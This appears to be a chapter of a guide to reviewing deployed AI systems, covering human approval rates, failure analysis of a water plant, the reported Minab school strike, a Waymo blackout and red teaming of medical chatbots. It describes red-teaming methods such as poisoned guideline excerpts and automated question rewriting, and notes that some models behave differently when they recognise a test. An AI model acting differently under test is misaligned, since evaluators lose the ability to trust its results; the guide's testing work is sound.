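A reviewer should not accept "a human approves every output" as a safeguard unless tests have measured how often the people approving outputs catch each serious type of error. The tests should include the least experienced staff who will do the job, working at the pace of the busiest shift. If they catch 55% of dangerous errors, the safety calculation should assume the other 45% get through.

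The approver also needs evidence other than the system's own conclusion, such as the original scan, and the authority to reject the output without being punished for the delay. They must know what each command does in each operating mode. The reviewer can check this by asking them to stop the system in a drill.

Staffing needs a separate calculation. At the US rate of about 340 targets a day in the war on Iran, checking each target for 15 minutes would take 85 hours a day, or about seven officers working 12-hour shifts and doing nothing else. An organisation with only two officers for the task would have to slow down or accept that most approvals were a formality.

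If two people must approve each output, the reviewer should measure how many errors get past both, because they may miss the same ones, especially if the second person knows what the first decided.

If people catch too few of the system's mistakes, the reviewer should judge the system as if it ran without supervision. The organisation can then give people more time, improve the evidence on the screen or limit what the system may do. It should repeat the test after any of these changes, and whenever a new software version makes different mistakes.

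## Tracing failures through data, suppliers and connected equipment

People who approve a system's outputs can catch an error only if they can see some sign of it. If the output and the evidence on the screen come from the same outdated record, they will agree, and even a careful person with plenty of time will probably approve the output. The model may be working as its developer intended, so an independent reviewer also has to examine the data that reach it, the software and equipment that act on its output, and the arrangements for operating without it.

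### Mapping what surrounds the model

In a hypothetical water plant, a model decides every five minutes how much chlorine a pump should add to the water. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much can make people ill. The model runs on a cloud company's computers. It uses readings from a chlorine sensor in the outlet pipe and a sensor that measures how cloudy the river is, along with a weather forecast from another company. A control program receives the model's decision and sets the pump.

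The reviewer starts at the pump, because the harm would begin there, and works backwards, asking at each step what comes in, who supplies it and how old it could be. Engineers call the pump an actuator, a part that acts on the physical world. The reviewer needs to know the most the pump can do, such as whether it could deliver ten times the normal dose. The reviewer also checks what happens if the signal stops, because some pumps shut down and others continue at the last setting.

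Information can get lost between the model and the pump. For example, the model might produce a dose with a warning that conditions are unusual, and the control program might pass on only the dose.

The reviewer checks when each observation in the data was made, which can be much earlier than the date on the file. A record that a clerk copied into a new database last week may describe a building that nobody has looked at for ten years. The reviewer also checks what the software does when a reading is missing. Repeating the last value is more dangerous than showing a blank, because a repeated value looks normal.

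Two products from different companies may run in the same data centre or use the same language model, so one bad update could stop both. A buyer can ask each supplier for a list of its own suppliers and for notice when the list changes.

The map should also show who would take over if the model stopped, what information they would have and how long they could keep going. A diagram only shows how people believe the plant works, so the reviewer should follow a few real readings from the sensor to the pump and compare the times at each step.

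### Searching the map for failures

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military set out in 1949, goes through a system part by part. For each part, a team asks how it could fail and what would happen next. Many teams then rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three ratings to decide what to fix first. For the water plant, the results might look like this:

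| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine sensor | Reads too low because algae coat it | Model adds too much chlorine | 8 | 4 | 9 | 288 |
| Data link | Delivers readings an hour late | Dose lags behind the river | 6 | 3 | 8 | 144 |
| Model | Misjudges an unusual flood | Wrong dose | 8 | 2 | 5 | 80 |
| Pump | Stops | Untreated water | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 |

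The model ranks third, so a reviewer who tested only the model would miss the two failures that scored higher. But the products are only a rough guide, because the ratings are rough ranks and an 8 isn't measurably twice as bad as a 4. The stopped pump has the lowest product even though it has the highest severity. In 2019, US and German car-industry associations replaced the product with a table that gives severity more weight, which is a sensible precaution elsewhere too.

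System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm instead. Nancy Leveson, who ran the missile-program experiment with Knight, developed the method at MIT, and she and John Thomas describe it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, such as water leaving the plant with too much chlorine. It then draws who or what gives commands to each part, and what information comes back. Next, it asks when each command would be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for the command to raise the dose:

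| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The dose stays the same when dirty river water arrives |
| Somebody or something gives it when it is harmful | The dose rises when chlorine is already high |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The dose rises an hour after the dirty water arrives |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The dose stays high after the river has cleared |

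Finally, the team asks why each of these might happen. For example, the dose could rise when chlorine is already high if the model relies on a faulty sensor. Suppose the model adjusts the dose to keep the sensor's reading at 1 milligram per litre, and algae coat the sensor until it shows only 20% of the true value. The model keeps raising the dose to hold the reading at 1, until the water contains 5. US rules allow a yearly average of up to 4. The operator's screen shows 1 the whole time, and an alarm connected to the same sensor doesn't go off.

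The same unsafe command can occur when no part is broken. Suppose a technician cleaning the sensor switches it to a mode that repeats its last reading, 0.9. The model adds chlorine, the reading stays at 0.9, and the model adds more. The sensor, the model and the pump are all doing what their makers specified. A team would be more likely to find this failure by asking why the model might be wrong about the water than by asking only how each part could break.

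Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. But *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman et al., 2019) reports similar results from applying both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system. The results of both methods also depend on who takes part, so the team should include someone who cleans the sensors.

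### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war on Iran, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to more than 180. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of this account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

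The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site, but images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate school entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The US military's target database still listed the building as military. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, relied on coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

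An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that wasn't connected to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, even though congressional auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

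The software that staff used to develop targets also contained warnings to recheck old intelligence. Three people told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab. US procedure includes optional vetting of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether anyone did this. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025.

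The military therefore had several safeguards on paper, and a reviewer could have tested each one before the war:

| Safeguard | What reportedly happened | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts record changes at a site | The note never reached the target database | Enter a test note and see whether it arrives |
| Software warns about old intelligence | Officials ignored the warnings | Count how many warnings people dismiss, and how quickly |
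| Staff vet the intelligence | Unclear whether anyone did | Pick 50 targets at random and ask for the vetting records |
| Specialists assess the risk to civilians | They did not assess this site | Compare the number of targets with the number they have time to assess |
| People review targets just before a strike | The error got through | Include a site that has changed since its last image, and see who notices |

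None of these tests requires access to a model. The reviewer could also have compared a random sample of target records with recent satellite images. If 5% of the records had been out of date, a sample of 60 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

### What part the Maven software played

The first reports played down the role of AI. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed those who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs. Former military leaders said the compound would have been a "deliberate target", which staff had selected in advance from a list built over decades. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.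 Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented it, since an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school.

Later reports attributed a larger role to the Maven Smart System, the targeting software. EconoTimes summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the internal review. They said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that it was then one of the sites Maven recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much, which is automation bias. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that the unpublished findings list flawed intelligence, outdated images and an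 overreliance on AI as causes.

Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

These accounts mostly fit together. The wrong entry was older than Maven and could have put the school on a list that people compiled by hand. But a recommendation can look as though someone has checked the facts behind it, and faster planning can leave less time to check them. It is not publicly known whether the strike would have gone ahead without the software. People remain responsible for the decision either way, but the reviewer still has to find out what would have stopped the error.

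Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. But more accurate software would have made no difference if nobody had run it on a recent image of the school. Albergotti reports that reviewers who noticed something odd would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, and that it was unclear whether anyone had done so.

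A supplier may not know how its product was used. Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA. When the supplier cannot provide this information, a reviewer needs the military's own logs.

### The unpublished findings

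The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. An official quoted by KEYT said the investigation was delayed because the failures went back years and involved many possible missteps, which needed further examination. In May, Central Command's head said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Crust News reports that by October the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. They were still unpublished in early December.

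The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to Crust News, the mission said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", and the US State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the software, have since made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. But Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases on its own. If an analyst removes a school from a Maven list and nobody corrects the original record, the school could reappear on the next list. To test for this, a reviewer can correct a dummy entry in one place and see whether every copy changes.

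### Power, water and transport

Utilities have the same problem of old data and unconnected software, and their systems also depend on each other. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that AI is becoming essential to power grids, transport and communications faster than anyone is safeguarding them. It points out that a failure in a bank's model might give a customer an unneeded fraud alert, while a failure in a model that controls a utility might cut off power and water. The paper compares the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. They have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

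AI in turn depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. Suppose a grid company uses a cloud-based tool to plan how to restore power after a blackout. If the blackout also cuts off the data centre or the company's internet connection, staff will lose the tool when they most need it. The reviewer should ask whether the company could restart its grid without any tool that needs the grid, and ask to see the results of a drill.

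Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace human workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They want safeguards now because they expect changes to become very expensive once utilities build their operations around AI. They could be wrong about the speed, but a utility can prepare cheaply by keeping its manual controls when it installs a new system.

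In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published more specific advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and equipment, such as the water plant's pump, that control physical processes. The agencies tell operators to consider first whether AI is the right solution, to keep people responsible for decisions and to include AI failures in their emergency plans. They also want systems to fail in a way that doesn't disrupt critical operations, and strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

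This is advice rather than evidence that the measures work, but a reviewer can still turn each recommendation into a request. If a utility says its AI tool fails safely, the reviewer can ask when somebody last switched it off during normal operation and what happened. New York's order that utilities list their uses of AI would help with the map, but a list of tools doesn't show what each tool depends on.

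### When one blackout stopped many cars

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights across a large part of the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the road, some at junctions, and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

A few days later, Waymo explained the failure in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm their assessment of the situation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but the blackout caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited too long for an answer.

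Suppose, for illustration, that ten remote workers answer requests from cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day they receive five a minute, and no car waits long. If a blackout raises the number to 40 a minute, 200 requests will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to ask will wait ten minutes for an answer. A test with one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal this delay, because a single car would not create a queue.

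Waymo says it introduced the remote check as a safety measure, out of caution. The check may have worked well as long as requests came one at a time, but Waymo had apparently not prepared for a shared condition, one that affects many parts of a system at once, on this scale.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. That should reduce requests, but the information has to reach the cars during a blackout, when mobile networks may also be failing. A reviewer would want to test the new version with the traffic lights out and the network slow at the same time.

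Other systems have similar bottlenecks. If a cloud failure stops an alert system at six hospitals, all six may call the same supplier's support line within minutes. The reviewer can list conditions that would affect many parts at once, such as a power cut, a heatwave, a cyberattack or a faulty update, and simulate each with the whole system at its busiest.

### How a shared cause defeats two safeguards

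Engineers often justify a dangerous system by pointing to two safeguards. Suppose each safeguard fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If their failures were independent, both would fail only once in a million times.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both. Let p be the chance that one safeguard fails on a demand and β the share of its failures that are common to both. The chance that both fail is

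βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers the shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this gives

0.0001 + 0.00000081 = 0.00010081,

or about once in 10,000 demands. That is 100 times as often as the independent calculation suggests. If the plant has ten demands a day, it can expect a double failure about every three years rather than every 270.

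| Share of failures that are common to both | Both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | Once in about 91,000 |
| 10% | Once in about 9,900 |
| 30% | Once in about 3,300 |

A third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would still defeat all three about once in 10,000 demands. Making each safeguard more reliable in other ways wouldn't help much either, because nearly all the double failures come from the shared cause. But removing nine-tenths of the shared failures would make double failures about nine times rarer.

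β is hard to estimate. Industrial engineers often assume a few per cent, up to about 10%, for ordinary equipment. A plant can check its own records, but they rarely contain many failures. If two of 20 recorded failures affected both safeguards, the best estimate is 10%, with a 95% range of 3% to 30%. The rate of double failures could then be anywhere from once in 35,000 demands to once in 3,300. Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so there is little reason to assume that β is as low as 10% for two AI models.

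It is usually more productive to look for the shared causes themselves. The reviewer lists the safeguards and what each one needs in order to work. In the water plant, the list might look like this:

| Safeguard | Needs the chlorine sensor | Needs mains power | Needs the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own limit on the dose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High-chlorine alarm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineer who checks readings from home | Yes | No | Yes |
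| Worker who tests water samples by hand | No | No | No |

Algae on one sensor would defeat three of the four safeguards. A second sensor would help, unless it sat in the same pipe and the same technician cleaned both on the same day. The safeguards in Minab seem to have had a similar weakness, because anyone who checked the target against the old database would have found it listed as military.

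### Testing manual operation and protective equipment

Many organisations have a plan for working without their AI system, and the reviewer should ask them to carry it out. Staff switch off the model, ideally at a busy time but with extra people standing by, and run the site by hand for at least a full shift. A short drill can miss problems such as tired staff, backup batteries that run down and forms that run out. In a hospital, nurses on one ward can use the paper scoring chart for a day while the alert system keeps running silently as a check.

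During a drill, the reviewer records how long staff take to notice that the model has stopped, how long they take to gain control, and which tasks they can't do. Some drills should be unannounced, because staff won't be warned of a real failure. In some, the model should give plausible wrong answers instead of stopping, because these are much harder to notice. For dangerous processes, staff can do the drills in a simulator.

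Reviewers need to compare the time it takes to detect and stop a failure with how fast harm develops. Suppose water from the plant reaches the first homes in 40 minutes. Staff take a sample by hand every hour, need ten minutes to test it and five more to stop the pump. If chlorine rises just after a sample, it could be 75 minutes before the pump stops, and people will already be drinking the water. To act within 40 minutes, staff would have to sample at least every 25 minutes. If the plant can't spare anyone for that, hand sampling may still limit the damage, but the plant can't count on it to prevent harm.

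Dangers that develop quickly need protective equipment that works without the AI or a person. The water plant could install a device that cuts off the chlorine pump when chlorine rises above a fixed level. The device should have its own sensor, its own power supply and simple logic that the AI cannot change. A pump that is physically unable to deliver a dangerous dose is better still, because no software error can override that limit.

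To check this, the reviewer first reads the wiring diagrams and confirms on site that the two sensors are separate. The plant then sends its treated water to waste while testers make the control program signal the pump to add too much chlorine, and they see whether the device shuts the pump off in time. They repeat the test with the model's computer disconnected, with the main sensor reading falsely low and with the mains power off. They also check who can override the device and whether anyone has, because maintenance staff sometimes bypass a device that keeps stopping the plant and may forget to reconnect it.

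Shutting equipment down is not always safe. Once the device cuts off the chlorine, the plant is producing untreated water, so it also needs a valve that stops the water from leaving and enough stored water to supply the town during repairs. Disconnecting a power station from the grid to protect it may black out a hospital. For each protective device, the reviewer should find out what state it leaves the system in, how long that state remains safe for people, and how often the device acts when nothing is wrong.

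## Running a red team and judging its findings

By this stage the reviewer knows what the model predicts, how staff use it and what equipment depends on it. A red team uses that knowledge to search for failures, including some that nobody has listed.

Red teaming comes from the armed forces. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military used the term as early as the 1960s, when a red team modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and a blue team represented the United States. Computer-security specialists later adopted the term for exercises in which they study a system as an attacker would. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew about red teaming unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest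 AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

In a hospital, a red team has to look for failures that happen by accident as well as those caused by attacks. Microsoft's red team imitates both attackers and ordinary users (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker elicits it.

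### Choosing the harms, the people and the version

Microsoft's team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to its possible causes. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that this is more likely to produce useful results than starting with a favourite technique. For a tool that drafts hospital discharge summaries, the harm might be a patient taking twice the right dose of a blood thinner at home. The tool might have copied an old dose or mixed up two patients' records. The team and the client should also agree, before the search starts, which findings would be serious enough to delay the launch.

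The team needs people who know the field and people who know the technology. A pharmacist will recognise a dangerous dose that looks normal to an engineer, and the engineer may know that the tool ignores the end of a very long record. Testers also need enough time. Feffer and colleagues examined six published exercises and found that members of the public typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two other exercises lasted six or seven months. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The client can reduce this problem by giving each pair of testers a different harm to look for and some time to follow their own ideas. Testers who read disturbing material need to be able to stop and to get support if they need it.

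Next, the team records the version of the model, the supplier's standing instructions to it, any filters, and the settings that control how much its answers vary. It should test the product the hospital will use, because the underlying model may behave differently on its own. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) typed a sample of cases into several medical AI products by hand. Wherever they could compare the results with automated tests run through a direct software connection, scores were lower for the hand-typed cases, though they ran the two sets of tests on different dates.

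### Searching, recording and repairing

The testers use fictional patients and a copy of the system that cannot affect anyone's care. They also need written permission, partly for their own legal protection. A good starting point is an ordinary case that the tool handles correctly. The testers then change one detail at a time, such as the patient's age or the order of the notes, to tell which change caused a failure. They should also ask follow-up questions, because a tool that answers the first question well may give a dangerous answer later.

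Each finding needs a record that would let a stranger repeat it. Here is an invented one for the discharge tool:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | Fictional patient 14, with the full text of all notes |
| System | Version 3.2, default settings, tested on 4 May |
| Failure | The summary gives the old dose of a blood thinner, twice the current one |
| Repeats | Wrong in 3 of 20 runs |
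| Severity | Could cause a fatal bleed |
| Would staff notice? | Probably not, because the new dose is in a separate note |

Three failures in 20 runs is a 15% failure rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 36%. That rate applies only to this patient's notes. The team should also record the attempts that found nothing, so others can tell how hard it searched.

Two people who know the field then independently rate the severity of each finding, and a third settles any disagreement. They should base the rating on how bad the harm would be and whether staff would catch it, and consider frequency only once someone has measured it.

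The developer usually makes the repair, and the red team tests it. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of this, because a repair can create new risks. For example, the developer might instruct the discharge tool always to use the most recent dose. That would fix the summary for patient 14, but if the latest note mentions a dose that the doctor considered and rejected, the tool might report that one. The team should therefore rerun the original case, several variations of it, and cases that worked before the repair. Sometimes the best repair is outside the model. The hospital could show the pharmacy's current prescription beside the draft, which would help with other dosing errors too.

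### People, scripts and automated search

A red team can let people search freely, work through a fixed list of cases, or use software that writes new cases and adapts them to the system's answers.

| | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People searching freely | Finding kinds of failure that nobody expected | Expensive and hard to repeat |
| A fixed list | Comparing products or versions | Misses anything not on the list |
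| Automated search | Trying thousands of variations | May produce unrealistic cases or misjudge the answers |

*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models on a fixed list of 500 cases. In each case, the model had to choose between a genuine excerpt from a medical guideline and an altered copy. The models chose the altered copy 40.6% of the time. For the most dangerous changes, such as a deleted allergy or a wrong dose, they chose it 54% to 62% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A hospital could use the same cases to check each new version of its own system. But as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out, a list loses its value if developers train their models on it. A reviewer should therefore keep some cases private.

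Microsoft turned to automation because it had too many products to test by hand. Software can also run the same case many times to estimate how often the AI system fails. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that language models are unreliable for judging answers in specialised fields such as medicine, where the team has relied on human experts.

Automated searches can produce alarming percentages. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, took exam questions that models had answered correctly and had software alter them, for up to five rounds, until the model got one wrong. The models eventually failed on 94% of the questions. If q is the chance of a wrong answer in one round, and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in k rounds is

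1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 0.43 and k = 5, this comes to 94%. A model that got fewer than half of the altered questions wrong could still be counted as failing on nearly all of the original questions. Physicians who checked samples of the altered questions found that some were invalid, up to 14% for one kind of change. The models clearly have a weakness, but the 94% doesn't measure how often they get ordinary medical questions wrong.

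The three approaches work well in sequence. People find a new kind of failure, software produces variations of it, and the best of these go on a fixed list for testing later versions.

### The Pentagon's military medicine pilot

The US Defense Department completed a red-teaming exercise on language models for military medicine in autumn 2024, according to Health.mil's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran the pilot with Humane Intelligence, which specialises in evaluating algorithms, and announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three well-known language models for two possible uses: summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot.

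The participants were volunteers from the military health system. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025) reports that they acted out realistic tasks with fictional cases and that the organisers hid the names of the models to prevent bias. The exercise produced over 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases. A spokesperson said some of the biases related to demographics, but officials would not say much more about the findings.

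The 800 findings are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. They would represent a 40% success rate over 2,000 attempts, but only 4% over 20,000. Several people may also have reported the same weakness, and the department described the findings only as "potential" vulnerabilities. Because officials did not name the models, a hospital considering one of them cannot use the results.

The department itself may have gained more. According to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, which reprints the announcement, the department planned to turn the findings into sets of test cases for evaluating future suppliers and was writing a guide for other parts of the military to run similar exercises. For an outside reader, the pilot mainly shows that a large organisation can recruit hundreds of its own clinical staff for this work.

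### Clinicians and engineers test a chatbot

For the Stanford-led study *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), Chang, Farah and colleagues brought together 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals. Each table had at least one person with medical expertise and one with technical expertise. The researchers asked participants to write difficult but realistic requests and told them not to use commands that nobody would give in real medical care.

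The participants wrote 376 different prompts. The researchers ran them on late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and later on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after the event. Two medically trained reviewers judged every answer, and a third settled disagreements.

| Version | Inappropriate answers, out of 376 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 16% |
| GPT-4 with internet access | 67 | 18% |
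| GPT-4o | 77 | 20% |

Over half of the 303 inappropriate answers contained factual errors, a third were biased, and about a quarter could have harmed a patient. Some errors were hard to spot. One fictional patient's record listed a caesarean section, but the model wrote that she had never been pregnant. When a participant asked for three references to support some advice, the model cited three real papers, none of which supported it. In another case, GPT-4 drafted a letter telling a man that he had brain cancer, although the doctor had said the letter would be left in the lobby of the man's office.

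The researchers also compared the model's answers to cases that differed only in the patient's race, gender or name. For a patient in pain after a fall, the model's plan included pain relief if the patient was white but not if the patient was Black. A reviewer who saw only one of the plans might not have noticed anything wrong.

GPT-3.5 answered 279 prompts appropriately, but 81 of those prompts got an inappropriate answer from at least one of the three newer versions. This is a good reason to rerun old test cases after every update. It doesn't prove that the newer versions had lost an ability, because testing three versions gave three chances for a failure, and a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

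The 20% overall rate comes from English-only prompts that people wrote at one academic centre to cause failures. Doctors who use the same chatbots for everyday work might see a much lower rate, or a higher one if their patients' records are longer and messier.

### Results for newer models

Studies from 2026 give mixed results. The clearest improvement appears when researchers give the same questions to older and newer models. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 690 scripted medical scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.887, GPT-4o 0.948 and GPT-5 0.979. But Claude Opus 4.1 scored zero on at least one scenario despite averaging 0.973.

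The researchers work for a company that sells medical AI, and they used GPT-5 to produce the first round of scores, including scores for its own answers. People then checked 10% of the answers and found that the automated judge tended to overrate sympathetic answers that left out an urgent safety step, for instance for a patient with chest pain or suicidal thoughts. A red team that uses an automated judge should therefore have clinicians read all the high-risk answers, including those the judge passed.

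Pan and colleagues reused 131 Stanford prompts that had produced errors in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They report an average error rate of 74% across 15 models from 2024 and 2025, although their separate averages for commercial and open models imply about 67%. The software that detected the errors was only 82% accurate. Some of the drop from 100% would also have occurred even if the models had not improved, because prompts chosen for causing failures usually cause fewer the next time, even in the same model.

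Newer models are not always safer. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,100 high-risk medical requests. A GPT-5 judge rated 0.2% of GPT-5.3's answers unsafe, compared with 4.1% of GPT-5.5's and 8.7% of Grok 4.3's. Extra medical training made some models far less safe. One small open model had an unsafe rate of 1.6%, but a version that others had adapted for medicine had a rate of 61.2%. Another medical version of the same model had a rate of only 4.8%, so a buyer has to test the exact version on offer.

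Longer test conversations can also reveal failures that don't appear in the first reply. In *TAF-MED* (2026), physicians judged GPT-5.4's first reply unsafe in 18% of 50 test conversations, but found at least one unsafe reply in 70% of them.

These percentages don't show a trend, because each team chose its own questions and its own definition of failure. A hospital that wants to know whether its system is improving should keep the cases and judging rules the same across versions.

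### Whether red teaming is only a show of safety

Feffer and colleagues argue that "red teaming" covers such different activities that the public learns very little from hearing that a company has done it. They reviewed six exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises differed in what the testers looked for, how much access they had and what the organisers published. All six found problems, but none led the company to withhold the model. Half published no examples of the harmful behaviour, and it was often impossible to tell whether anyone had fixed it. The researchers conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them.

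The term "red teaming" is still used loosely. The *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026) covers an AI assistant for people who care for older adults, run by the US research organisation NORC. It defines red teaming as a test by "independent evaluators", yet all five testers were NORC staff. Their work may have been useful, but a reader who saw only the definition would assume that outsiders had done it.

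Practitioners have a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Drawing on this work, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that red teaming takes much more human effort than running a standard set of questions but can uncover new kinds of harm, which those questions can't measure because nobody has defined them yet. They also found weaknesses in the ordinary software around a model that a test of the model alone would have missed. They write that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete" and do not present red teaming as a guarantee.

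Feffer and colleagues accept much of this. In every exercise they studied, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also acknowledge that companies may do more in private than they disclose. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what happens after red teams find real failures. Microsoft's account doesn't settle that, because it comes from the company's own staff and doesn't include the number of weaknesses that product teams fixed.

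A client can tell whether its own red team is more than a show by asking what changed because of it. Feffer and colleagues note that insiders may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while outsiders usually lack the power to block one. Before testing begins, the client should therefore name someone who can postpone the launch and whose bonus does not depend on the launch date. The final report should list the repairs, the remaining failures and the harms nobody looked for.

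### What a finding proves

A repeatable finding proves that a failure exists in the version tested, but it does not show how often the failure will occur in use, because the testers chose cases likely to cause it.

Imagine that the discharge tool makes a serious error in 20% of the red team's difficult cases and in 0.5% of ordinary ones. If a share s of the hospital's patients resemble the difficult cases, the overall error rate is

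0.20s + 0.005(1 − s).

If 2% of a hospital's patients are like this, the tool will make a serious error for about 0.9% of all patients there. In a hospital where 30% are like this, the figure is 6.4%, about seven times as high, even though the red team's results are the same for both hospitals.

To estimate how often failures occur, the reviewer needs a random sample of ordinary cases. Wu and colleagues came closer to this than a red team would, because they built their test from 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed. A red team that looks only for false statements would miss most omissions, so testers should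 write down what a good answer must include before they read the system's answer.

Failing to find a problem is weaker evidence than finding one, and estimating how many problems remain undiscovered takes a separate calculation. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so they may behave well during a red-team exercise but not in ordinary use.

The client doesn't always need to know how often a failure occurs before acting. If a failure could kill a patient and staff would probably not notice it, one repeatable example is enough reason to repair the system or restrict its use. For a milder failure, the hospital can first search the logs of its silent trial for similar cases and count how many went wrong.

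## Working out how much a clean test result proves

When a test finds nothing wrong, the system may be sound, or its failures may be too rare to show up in the cases tested. The reviewer can calculate how common those failures could still be.

### The rule of three

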